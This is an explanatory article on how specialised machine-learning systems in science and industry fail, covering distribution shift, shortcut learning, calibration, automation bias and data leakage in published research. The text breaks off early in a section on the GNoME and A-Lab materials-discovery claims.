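# Safety and oversight of specialised analytical AI systems in science, engineering and industry

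## What specialised analytical AI systems are and how they fail

A specialised analytical AI system is a machine-learning system built for one technical task, whose output is a prediction, a measurement, a control action or a design that people can check against the physical world. Examples include weather models, networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, camera systems that look for cracks and particles in vials of medicine, and models that predict the folded shape of a protein. To build such a system, engineers choose a flexible formula, often a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and a computer adjusts those numbers until the formula fits a set of examples. The engineers do not write out the rule that leads from input to output.

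Most public argument about AI safety concerns generative systems, which produce text, images, audio or video, rather than specialised analytical ones. The failures of specialised systems look more like ordinary engineering failures, such as a cracked part leaving the factory or a pump that keeps running on a bearing about to seize. But several of the causes come from machine learning itself, and a system with these problems can still score well on a standard test.

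### What counts as one

Specialised systems come in a few common forms. A classifier sorts inputs into fixed classes. For example, it takes a vibration recording from a motor and returns "healthy", "inner ring damaged" or "outer ring damaged". A regression model returns a number, such as tomorrow's temperature. A surrogate approximates a slow physics simulation. Engineers might simulate the airflow over a few thousand wing shapes, at several hours each, train a network on the results, and get an estimate of the drag on a new shape in a fraction of a second. A learned controller picks actions, for instance by reading a tank's temperature every few seconds and adjusting a valve to hold it at 60 degrees.

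*The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025) makes much the same distinction between "narrow" AI, with the protein model AlphaFold as its example, and general-purpose AI trained on broad data for flexible use. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) calls a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks. By that definition, a model with an enormous number of parameters can still be specialised.

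The technique a system uses also doesn't determine whether it is a specialised analytical system. Diffusion, the method behind many image generators, starts from random noise and removes it in steps until something plausible remains. Some weather models use diffusion to produce many possible forecasts for the next week, and AlphaFold 3 uses it to place the atoms of a molecule. Both count as specialised analytical systems because temperature readings or laboratory measurements can show that their output was wrong.

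The boundary between specialised systems and general-purpose models is harder to draw. Kerry and Mishra report that businesses now use generative tools for some jobs that specialised systems used to do, including medical imaging and fraud detection. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper on policing, argue that a system should be classified by its underlying model, however narrow the product built on it. By that rule, a chatbot model prompted to inspect photographs of welds is not a specialised system. The drawback is that the rule excludes such a tool even though a weld is either cracked or not, so a factory could count the tool's errors just as it would count those of a dedicated inspection system.

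### Training, testing and use

Bearings, the rings of balls or rollers that let a shaft turn freely, make a convenient example. An engineer who wants a fault detector first collects recordings x₁ to x_N from bearings in known condition, and attaches to each the right answer, its label y. These pairs are the training data. A loss function L puts a number on how wrong each answer is, and training searches for the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

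average loss = (1/N) × [L(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f_θ(x_N), y_N)]

A low average error on the training examples proves little, because the parameters were fitted to those examples. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard remedy, which is to divide the data into three separate sets. The engineer fits the parameters on the training set, uses the validation set to choose between designs, and scores the final choice once on the test set, which has not been used until then. If information from the test set reaches the model earlier, which is called data leakage, the score comes out too high.

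Someone must also set a threshold before the detector is put into use. The model returns a score for each recording, and the system raises an alarm when the score passes the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of real faults that the detector catches, but reduces specificity, the share of healthy bearings that it clears. The plant's operators then decide what an alarm triggers, perhaps a visit from a technician or an automatic stop.

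Even a properly measured test score only estimates performance on new data drawn in the same way as the test data, and conditions in a factory change after the recordings are collected.

### Changed conditions and false clues

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Alam, Ahsan and Raman (2025) measured its effect in *Multimodal Bearing Fault Classification Under Variable Conditions*. They trained a network on vibration and motor-current recordings from a test rig at Paderborn University, with the shaft turning at 1,500 revolutions per minute. The best versions sorted 94 to 96 per cent of recordings correctly into three classes. On recordings from the same rig at other settings, accuracy was 90 per cent with a lighter load torque, 76 per cent with the sideways force on the bearing cut from 1,000 to 400 newtons, and 40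 per cent with the shaft slowed to 900 revolutions per minute. Outer-ring faults made up about 41 per cent of the original recordings, so a program that always answered "outer ring" would have been about as accurate as the network was at the slower speed.

The physical reason is that a damaged spot knocks each time a ball rolls over it, so the rhythm of the knocks follows the speed of the shaft. *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* (2025) makes the more general point that speed changes can leave features in the signal strong enough to obscure the fault pattern. The starting figure of 94 to 96 per cent is probably too high, because Alam and colleagues cut the recordings into overlapping windows and seem to have put windows from the same bearing in both the training and test data. When they retrained most of the network on recordings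 made at 900 revolutions per minute, accuracy recovered to 92 per cent. Retraining requires labelled examples from the new conditions, and somebody has to notice that conditions have changed.

Sometimes a model is flawed from the start, and a small change exposes the flaw. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the data at hand. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to its questioner. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found a case in factory inspection. Their detector compared each new photograph of a product with photographs of defect-free ones and flagged any that differed too much. It did well on bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. When they traced which parts of the image drove the result,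 they found that most of the evidence came from the real defect, but some came from unrelated fine-grained detail in the background.

A software change replaced the crude method of shrinking the photographs with a better one that smooths jagged edges. The pictures improved, but the fine detail disappeared, every anomaly score dropped, and the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. More testing on the old photographs would not have revealed this problem beforehand.

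It isn't always clear whether a clue that a model uses is a shortcut. Chip makers map which chips failed on each silicon wafer, and the pattern of failures can help identify the cause. In *Hidden Clues in WM-811K*, Tolani (2026) erased every failure mark from 25,513 such maps in eight defect classes, leaving only the layout of the chips. A network trained on these blanked maps still scored 0.38 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that weighs all classes equally, compared with 0.125 for random guessing and 0.86 with the full maps. For one class, a ring of failures around the edge, the layout alone gave a score of 0.90. Tolani suggests that certain layouts may really be prone to certain defects, or that the link may be an accident of this dataset. In either case, a plant that introduces a new chip design could lose the accuracy gained from layout.

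### Stated confidence and rare faults

Many systems return a probability as well as a verdict, or instead of one. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match actual frequencies. Of the parts that a well-calibrated model rates as 2 per cent likely to be defective, about 2 per cent are defective.

Suppose that scrapping a part costs €10 and shipping a defective one costs €200. Shipping is cheaper as long as the chance of a defect is below 5 per cent. The model estimates a 2 per cent chance for each part in a batch, so the factory ships the batch and expects to lose an average of €4 a part. If 8 per cent of such parts are actually defective, the average loss is €16 a part and scrapping them would have been cheaper. The same model may rank parts perfectly from most to least likely to be defective, so a test of ranking alone would not reveal that its estimates are too low.

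Megahed and Chen (2026), in *Beyond CLIP*, propose a way to correct the defect probabilities of image classifiers, and note that a manufacturer with few faults may struggle to collect even 50 pictures of defective products. That scarcity makes calibration hard to achieve and to check. To check whether 1 per cent of the parts given a 1 per cent probability of being defective actually are, an engineer needs about 3,000 such parts to find about 30 defects.

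Rarity also does something odd to alarms. Take a detector with 99 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity, on a line where 1 part in 1,000 is faulty. Out of 100,000 parts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Sound | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are right, which is 9 per cent. The detector performs as specified, but sound parts are so common that the 1 per cent it wrongly flags far outnumber the faulty parts it catches. Raising specificity to 99.9 per cent would make about half the alarms right. Plain accuracy is misleading here, because a broken detector that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.9 per cent of parts correctly, more than the working one does. Vieira and colleagues therefore warn against accuracy and prefer measures that do not depend on how common faults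 are.

A model's probabilities can also mislead when faults are rarer in use than in training. Engineers often train on equal numbers of faulty and sound parts, because otherwise the training data would contain very few faults. If a model is well calibrated on such a mixture, an output of 90 per cent means the evidence favours a fault by 9 to 1. On the real production line, where sound parts outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1, the same evidence gives odds of a fault of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9 per cent.

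A plant can rule out many false alarms by testing each flagged part again. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 91 per cent of the parts that failed both would be faulty. Two cameras under the same lamp will not achieve this, because the same glint would fool both.

### Decline in service

Models can also get worse over time without being changed. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested each of four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, chosen because none contained an abrupt change. They trained each model on one year of data, tested it at randomly chosen later dates, and divided its later error by its error at the start. Quality fell with age in 91 per cent of the 128 combinations.

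That figure combines mild and severe cases, and none of the data came from a factory. The pattern of decline is more troubling than the figure itself, because some models stayed accurate for about a year, which could persuade a plant to stop checking them, and then deteriorated sharply. A different type of model stayed accurate throughout on the same data.

The plant may not find out for some time, either. A person checks the vials that an automated inspector rejects, and soon sees any false alarms. But the vials it passes go to customers, so its misses are discovered months later through complaints, if at all. *Validation is not enough*, a paper on clinical AI, describes the same problem in hospitals, where the outcomes needed to judge a model arrive late or give a biased picture.

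Spot checks of passed parts can miss a large decline in a detector's performance. If the detector in the table began missing 26 per cent of faulty parts instead of 1 per cent, a sample of 1,000 passed parts would contain only about 0.26 faulty parts on average, and most samples would contain none. A better test is to feed the system parts with known defects at regular intervals and count how many it catches.

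### The people in the loop

Companies usually respond to these problems by putting a person in charge of the final decision. The main worry with this approach is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

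Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The AI was fictional, and after an opening run of correct suggestions, 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate.

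Other evidence is weaker. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of pilots choosing an airport, one pilot in eight working without AI support picked Hanover without considering its heavy traffic. With three versions of an AI aid that favoured Hanover, the numbers were three, four and six in eight. In groups that small, the difference between one and three could be chance, though six is harder to dismiss. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies reporting automation bias had used paid online volunteers with no stake in the task. When experts did tasks close to their real work, the effect was much weaker or absent. The mammogram readers seem to be an exception.

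Factory workers can make the opposite error and rely on an AI too little. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked 48 workers at a Siemens plant to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. The AI alone would have caught 92.9 per cent of the defects. Workers who saw only its score for each board caught 82.0 per cent. They overruled 86.4 per cent of its wrong outputs, but also 6.5 per cent of its right ones, which were far more numerous. Nobody had told them how accurate the AI was. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises earlier research that calls over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". An operator who gets ten false alarms for every real one, as in the table above, has good reason to rely on the system less, which can lead to disuse.

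Workers who also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the suspicious area, caught 93.0 per cent of the defects. The evidence that explanations help more generally is mixed. When Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with radiologists, heatmaps improved overall performance, but radiologists who had them overruled 50.8 per cent of the AI's wrong outputs, compared with 57.7 per cent for those who did not. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong.

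### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system runs through n trials without a single failure. How high could its true failure rate still be?

Call that rate p. The chance of getting through one trial is 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, the chance of getting through all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

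(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Claiming a rate below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million trials without a failure, and for many safety functions nobody can run that many. In general, n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n. The 95 per cent confidence means that if the true rate were above this bound, n trials would all succeed less than 5 per cent of the time. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

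The formula requires independent trials, a condition that is harder to meet than it looks. Alam and colleagues cut recordings from 29 bearings into 29,783 windows and put 5,957 of them in one test set. Windows from the same bearing resemble each other, so they are not independent. If a detector had made no mistakes on that test set, treating every window as an independent trial would give a failure rate below 0.05 per cent. For a claim about new bearings, the number of independent trials is closer to 29, which raises the bound to about 10 per cent.

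The trials must also be representative, with the speeds, products, lighting and awkward cases of real use in their real proportions. Ten thousand easy cases don't show how the system will handle the hard one that turns up once a month. Someone must also be able to recognise a failure when it happens, since a clean record could otherwise mean that failures went unnoticed. The count applies only to one version of the system in one set of conditions, so strictly speaking it restarts from zero after retraining or a change of camera.

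### The argument that narrow systems are easier to make safe

Despite these problems, there is a serious argument that specialised systems are easier to make safe than general ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues base it on software engineering, where engineers usually control a complex system by dividing it into modules with clearly defined jobs. They can then test each module separately, and sometimes prove it correct. They can also limit each module to what it needs. For example, a model that reads images does not need an internet connection, and a flaw in it can do less damage without one. The paper also argues that models with more parameters, trained on mixed data from the web, give attackers more room to plant bad data and make that data harder to find.

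Relins and Birks argue that much of the work of making a narrow system safe is already part of building it, because the developer has to define the task, collect labelled examples and measure errors. The developer knows the error rate, can break it down by group and can investigate which inputs drove a given result. Because the output is a score or a class, an organisation can say where the tool's contribution ends and a person's responsibility begins. Findings from one site are useful at the next because the task is the same. Narrow systems also take time and skill to build, so they arrive slowly enough for regulators and auditors to keep up.

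Relins and Birks accept that the record of narrow systems in criminal justice is too poor to support any guarantee. El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that learned systems are ill-suited to the precise specifications that allow ordinary software to be proved correct. This seems to be the weakest point of the argument, because engineers use machine learning largely where they cannot write the rule down. For example, nobody has a formal definition of what a cracked vial looks like in a photograph. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also accept that a tool fitted too closely to one setting may stop working outside it, which is more or less what happened to the bearing classifier at 900 revolutions per minute.

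There is also a statistical argument for generality. Stein's paradox shows that someone estimating three or more quantities can get a lower total error, on average, by pooling the data than by treating each quantity separately. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that this argument ignores the computation required and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from. The second objection is weaker for a factory that trains its system on data from its own sensors.

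The claim about measurement is the strongest part of the argument, but being able to measure a system's performance does not mean that anyone has done so. The bearing classifier and the photograph inspector both had clear tasks and good scores, and both failed when something ordinary changed. The argument would be weaker if capable teams, working on questions with definite answers, kept reporting results that failed when others checked them. It would also be weaker if components that passed every test alone caused harm once connected to a machine or a crew, if good results at one plant were a poor guide to results at the next, or if outsiders could not get the data and logs needed for an audit. It would be stronger if routine measurement revealed failures before anyone got hurt.

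## Data leakage in research that uses machine learning

Data leakage is one of the main reasons capable teams keep reporting results that fail when others check them. Alam and colleagues' bearing classifier is probably a small example, since it may have scored well partly by recognising individual bearings. A plant that installed such a classifier would eventually discover the problem. Models in scientific papers rarely get that kind of test, because they are built to support a claim and may never be put to use.

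In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) tried to find out how common leakage is. They looked for reviews in which researchers had checked machine-learning work in their own field for errors. They found 22 reviews from 17 fields, including radiology, nutrition, software engineering and satellite imaging. All 22 reported leakage, affecting 294 papers in total.

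That number is a count, not a rate. Kapoor and Narayanan present it as a lower bound because different fields have different names for the same mistake, so they could not search systematically. Most of the reviewers also read only the papers, and many errors are visible only in the code. The count has also been corrected. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gave a figure of 329, which included all 62 papers in one radiology review. Their later list counts 16 of those 62.

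By May 2024 that running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The share of affected papers varies widely between reviews: 156 of 171 in law, 39 of 50 in a second radiology review, and 11 of 58 in software engineering. Medical fields dominate the list. Kapoor and Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, suspect that this is because medicine checks its own work more carefully, and they think the true total is far higher.

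### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort the errors into eight types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | A team scores its model on the same patients it learned from |
| Preparing training and test data together | A team copies its rare cases to balance the dataset and only then splits it, so copies of one case land on both sides |
| Choosing features on the whole dataset | A team picks the most telling genes out of thousands with the test patients included |
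| Duplicates | The same X-ray appears twice in a public collection, once in each set |
| Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from a list of medicines that includes blood-pressure pills |
| Temporal leakage | A model learns from records up to 2010 and the test asks it about 2005 |
| Dependent samples | Tissue images from one patient appear in both sets, though the claim is about new patients |
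| Sampling bias | An autism study leaves out the borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose |

Some forms of leakage are textbook errors. Illegitimate features are harder to spot, because a programmer may not know that a medicine listed in the data treats the condition being predicted. Dependence between samples can be an open research problem, because researchers may not know which samples are related. For example, proteins from one family resemble each other, and a random split puts members of the family in both the training and test sets. Earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage, and doing so stretches the term, but Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also produces a test score that is too high for the claim it supports.

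### A score of 76 per cent on pure noise

*Common pitfalls*, part of the manual for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, demonstrates how large the effect of leakage can be. Its example program creates 200 samples, each with 10,000 random numbers as features, and labels each sample 0 or 1 at random. The features are unrelated to the labels, so a test without leakage should give an accuracy of about 50 per cent.

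The program then picks the 25 features that best match the labels across all 200 samples, before splitting the samples into 150 for training and 50 for testing. The trained model gets 38 of the 50 test samples right, or 76 per cent. Tossing a coin would do that well less than once in a thousand attempts. When the program splits the samples first and picks 25 features using only the training samples, accuracy drops to 50 per cent.

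The arithmetic behind this is simple. In 200 samples, the correlation between a random feature and a random label is typically about 1/√200, or 0.07, in one direction or the other. The best 25 of 10,000 features are the top 0.25 per cent, and on a bell curve those lie at least three standard deviations from zero:

3 × 0.07 ≈ 0.21

Each chosen feature has a correlation of about 0.21 or more with the labels. These correlations arose by chance in the 200 samples, which include the 50 test samples, so they hold in the test as well. Each feature alone predicts the labels only weakly, but a model that combines 25 of them can appear quite accurate.

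Genetics research is especially prone to data leakage because a study may measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a textbook chapter, describes a 2002 reanalysis by Ambroise and McLachlan of data with fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 genes. The original method gave an error rate close to zero, and could do so even when the labels were scrambled.

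### The civil-war papers

Kapoor and Narayanan also did their own detailed study of research on predicting civil wars. Political scientists try to make these predictions from facts such as a country's income and form of government. Their standard tool was logistic regression, which gives each variable a weight, adds up the weighted values and turns the sum into a probability. From 2016, several papers reported that more complex methods predicted civil wars much more accurately, sometimes almost perfectly. These methods included random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and AdaBoost, which adds trees one at a time and gives more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong.

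Kapoor and Narayanan's search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, used a separate test set and provided complete code and data. This let them check the code and redo the analysis wherever they found a mistake. Four of the 12 papers contained errors, and these were the only ones that claimed complex models beat logistic regression: Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Wang (2019), and Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019). All four had appeared in leading political science journals.

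The table gives the scores before and after correction. For the first three papers, the score is the AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the fourth, it is the share of correct predictions.

| Paper | Error | Best tree-based model | Best logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
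| Muchlinski and colleagues | Filled gaps in training and test data together | 0.94 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Reused a dataset with gaps filled that way | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Wang | Reused the same dataset | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Used variables that give away the answer | 0.990 → 0.974 | 0.987 → 0.972 |

Muchlinski and colleagues used a test set in which more than 95 per cent of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. They filled the gaps with a program that estimates missing values from the rest of the data. For the test cases, those data included the answer, war or peace, so the program could give a peaceful country the values that usually go with peace. One important variable was the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy. Its values for war and peace overlapped heavily in the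 original data, but the values that the program filled in for the training data didn't overlap at all.

This also explains why complex models gained more from the leak. A random forest can learn that a narrow band of export figures indicates peace, but logistic regression cannot, because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as a variable increases. Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed the mechanism on simulated data with a single, moderately useful variable. The more of its values they deleted and refilled in this way, the more accurate the random forest appeared.

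Colaresi and Mahmood, and then Wang, had the same problem because they used the dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had released. Kaufman and colleagues made a different mistake. They tried to predict whether a country was at war in a given year, but their inputs included other researchers' counts of the civil wars in progress there.

The corrected figures are also uncertain. The test set of Muchlinski and colleagues contained only 19 outbreaks of war, so the difference between 0.64 and 0.68 means little, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not recommend testing anything on data that is 95 per cent missing. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One of them, by Blair and Sambanis, reported an AUC of 0.85 from a test with 11 outbreaks, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure runs from 0.66 to 0.95. The reanalysis removes the evidence that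 complex models predict civil war better than simple ones, but it doesn't prove that they never could.

### Weak baselines

Kaufman and colleagues also compared their models with a weak baseline, a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1 per cent of the time. A rule that repeats last year's outcome is right 97.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than their corrected AdaBoost model. Even without leakage, a model can therefore look impressive only because it was compared with a weak baseline.

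McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for this problem in research on fluids in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. Engineers describe moving air or water with partial differential equations, which relate changes in quantities such as speed and pressure across space and time. Conventional programs solve these equations approximately on a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to solve them faster.

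McGreivy and Hakim set two conditions for a fair comparison between a machine-learning method and a conventional solver. The methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a conventional solver also gets faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. The conventional solver must also be an efficient one for the equation in question. McGreivy and Hakim found 76 articles that claimed to beat a conventional solver, and judged that 60 (79 per cent) failed at least one condition, 14 met both and two were doubtful. The articles that met both tended to report smaller gains.

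They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional method won seven. One network that its developers had reported as 24 times faster was 10 times slower. Another, reported as 12 times faster, was between 35 and 500 times slower. A well-known network with a reported thousandfold speed-up was still faster, but only by a factor of seven, once the conventional solver ran on a grid of 7 by 7 cells instead of 64 by 64.

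These ten were mostly highly cited articles on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, so they may be less informative about the flow around a real aircraft. The review also left out weather and climate models. The verdicts on the other articles depend on the judgement of two specialists, although they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure.

McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers leave out unfavourable results. Physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy an equation directly, are generally much slower than conventional solvers. Of the 76 articles that claimed an advantage in speed or cost, 61 mentioned relative speed in the abstract. Only 5 of the 60 articles that used physics-informed neural networks on fluid problems did, so people who read only abstracts would rarely learn that these networks are slower.

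### Predicting what a gene change does

Biologists want to predict what happens inside a cell when they turn a gene up or down, without running every experiment. Several groups have built deep-learning models for this, some first trained on measurements from millions of single cells. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one such model, reported that GEARS outperformed the alternatives. For single genes, these were an older deep-learning model, a method that spreads each effect along a network of linked genes, and a baseline that predicts no change.

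Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested GEARS and six other models. They used an experiment that had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in cancer cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then predicted the other half. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits. The main competitor was one line of arithmetic:

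predicted activity = (activity after changing A) + (activity after changing B) − (activity in untouched cells)

The activities are expressed as logarithms, so adding them multiplies the effects. If changing A doubles the activity of some third gene and changing B triples it, the formula predicts a sixfold rise when both are changed. The formula uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models made substantially larger errors than it did.

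Adding the effects of single genes may work well because genes seldom interact. In the full data, only 5,035 of 124,000 combinations departed clearly from the sum. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues therefore also tested whether the models could find those exceptions, which an additive formula cannot do by definition. No model did better than a baseline that predicts no change. In another test, on single genes that had not been changed in the training data, no model consistently predicted better than the average outcome of all the training experiments.

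A simple linear model that used data from gene-change experiments in a different cell line was the method that consistently performed best. This suggests that the right kind of experiment helps more than a huge collection of ordinary cell measurements. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from the drug company Pfizer, also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning models.

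Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check the code. The developers of one model, CPA, sent a correction, but it lowered CPA's score, so the published figures use the original version. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues acknowledge that their study is limited to four datasets, all from cell lines the models' developers had used themselves.

Miller and colleagues replied publicly in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025). They blame the scoring, not the models, and want scores that clearly separate a known good prediction from a known bad one. Slides from a 2025 workshop at EMBL, the European laboratory where Huber works, set out the dispute. *Systema*, another benchmark, is based on the fact that altered cells differ from untouched ones in some ways whichever gene the experimenters changed.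 A prediction that captures only this shared difference can score well on a commonly used measure while revealing nothing about the particular gene.

The reply is partly convincing against the comparison with the average outcome, because an average consists largely of that shared difference. It seems weaker against the result on pairs, where the formula uses the separate effects of the two genes. Beating an "uninformative" baseline is also a weak test for models that cost so much more to train. *Systema* itself found that simple averages performed about as well as three leading models on ten datasets. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a later review, concludes that "the jury is still out" and advises choosing scores to suit the intended use. For example, a drug company that wants the ten most promising genes out of a thousand needs a good ranking, and a model with a mediocre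 average error might still provide one.

### Remedies

Good software prevents some types of leakage. The scikit-learn manual recommends a "pipeline", which bundles the preparation steps with the model so that all of them learn from the training data only. A pipeline would prevent the error in the noise example, but it can't detect a variable that gives away the answer.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, in which researchers must argue that the test data stayed separate, that every feature is legitimate and that the test cases represent the population the claim is about. *REFORMS* (2023), by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, is a broader checklist of 32 items for reporting a machine-learning study. Checklists remind honest authors what to check and give reviewers specific claims to challenge. But authors can fill one in wrongly, and nobody can detect the errors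 without the code and data.

There is little evidence that such forms prevent errors. Kapoor and Narayanan tried their info sheet on the four civil-war papers and concluded that it would have exposed every leak, but they already knew what the errors were. Checklists have improved reporting in the few fields that adopted them, but better reporting does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. No trial seems to have compared the error rates of papers with and without REFORMS, even in 2025 or 2026.

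Releasing code and data has a better record, at least in that it made the civil-war reanalysis possible. Kapoor and Narayanan write that nobody could have found those errors by reading the papers. Even with the code and data, a reader has to look in the right place. Two published critiques had already examined the work of Muchlinski and colleagues, who responded with revised code, but the faulty gap-filling remained.

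Independent reanalysis can also come years after publication. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a cancer paper published in *Nature* in 2020 had gathered more than 600 citations before anyone discovered leakage in it. Outsiders sometimes react much faster, as chemists did when they disputed the new materials reported by the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory.

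In a held-out challenge, an independent organiser keeps the answers secret and scores everyone's predictions in the same way, which avoids much of the trouble that arises when people test their own models. McGreivy and Hakim give the protein-folding contest CASP as an example, and suggest that funders pay scientists to set similar problems. They think a suitable problem is one that conventional methods cannot solve or can solve only with great labour, whose answer people can verify, and whose solution the field would value. However, entrants tend to optimise for the single measure that decides the ranking, and in the gene-change dispute the experts disagree about what that measure should be.

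McGreivy and Hakim also want journals to offer registered reports, in which reviewers judge a study's plan before anyone runs the experiment and the journal commits to publishing the results, whatever they are. This would help most with the problem of negative results going unpublished.

The clearest sign of change so far is in the use of baselines. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* (2025) introduces a deep-learning model that its developers tested against the linear baseline from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues. A developer who omits that comparison will now probably have to explain why. But this change came only after a published result embarrassed the field, and most other fields haven't had such a result.

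### Who answers for a wrong result

Kapoor and Narayanan place the burden of proof on the researchers who make a claim, but little happens to researchers who fail to meet it. Kapoor and Narayanan cite evidence that papers that fail to replicate are cited more than those that hold up, and McGreivy and Hakim add that careers in the field depend on machine learning proving useful. Neither pair accuses anyone of bad faith. Narayanan has had several such failures in his own applied work and expects more.

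Many journals do not require authors to show reviewers their code or data, and reviewers who receive them seldom have time to rerun an analysis. Kapoor told a reporter, in an article reposted by Machine Learning Times, that academia has no mechanism for rooting out irreproducible papers. Funders could help by paying for challenges or reanalysis, but nothing obliges them to. Little law applies either, since the EU's AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

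Researchers are nominally responsible for data leakage in their own papers, but nobody has the job of finding it. Kapoor and Narayanan became interested in the subject in 2020, during a graduate seminar at Princeton that Narayanan was teaching and Kapoor was taking.

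## Materials discovery: GNoME and the A-Lab

Most of the models in the leakage papers were never tested outside their own data. Researchers in Berkeley, California, built a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, to test predicted materials by experiment. Its robots made compounds that the team knew only from calculations, and then measured the products. In November 2023 the team reported 41 new compounds in 17 days. On the same day, Google DeepMind reported that its system GNoME had found hundreds of thousands of stable crystals by computation. Chemists soon disputed both claims, and the A-Lab team has since corrected its own.

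### How GNoME predicts stability

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in three dimensions. It tends to break up if its atoms would have less energy in some other combination. Physicists can estimate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation, but DFT is too slow to run on a billion candidate crystals.

GNoME uses a neural network to choose which candidate materials to run calculations on, as Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. The network represents a crystal as a graph, in which each point is an atom and links connect neighbouring atoms. Each point initially records only the atom's element. The network updates the points with information from their neighbours over several steps, then uses them all to estimate the crystal's total energy.

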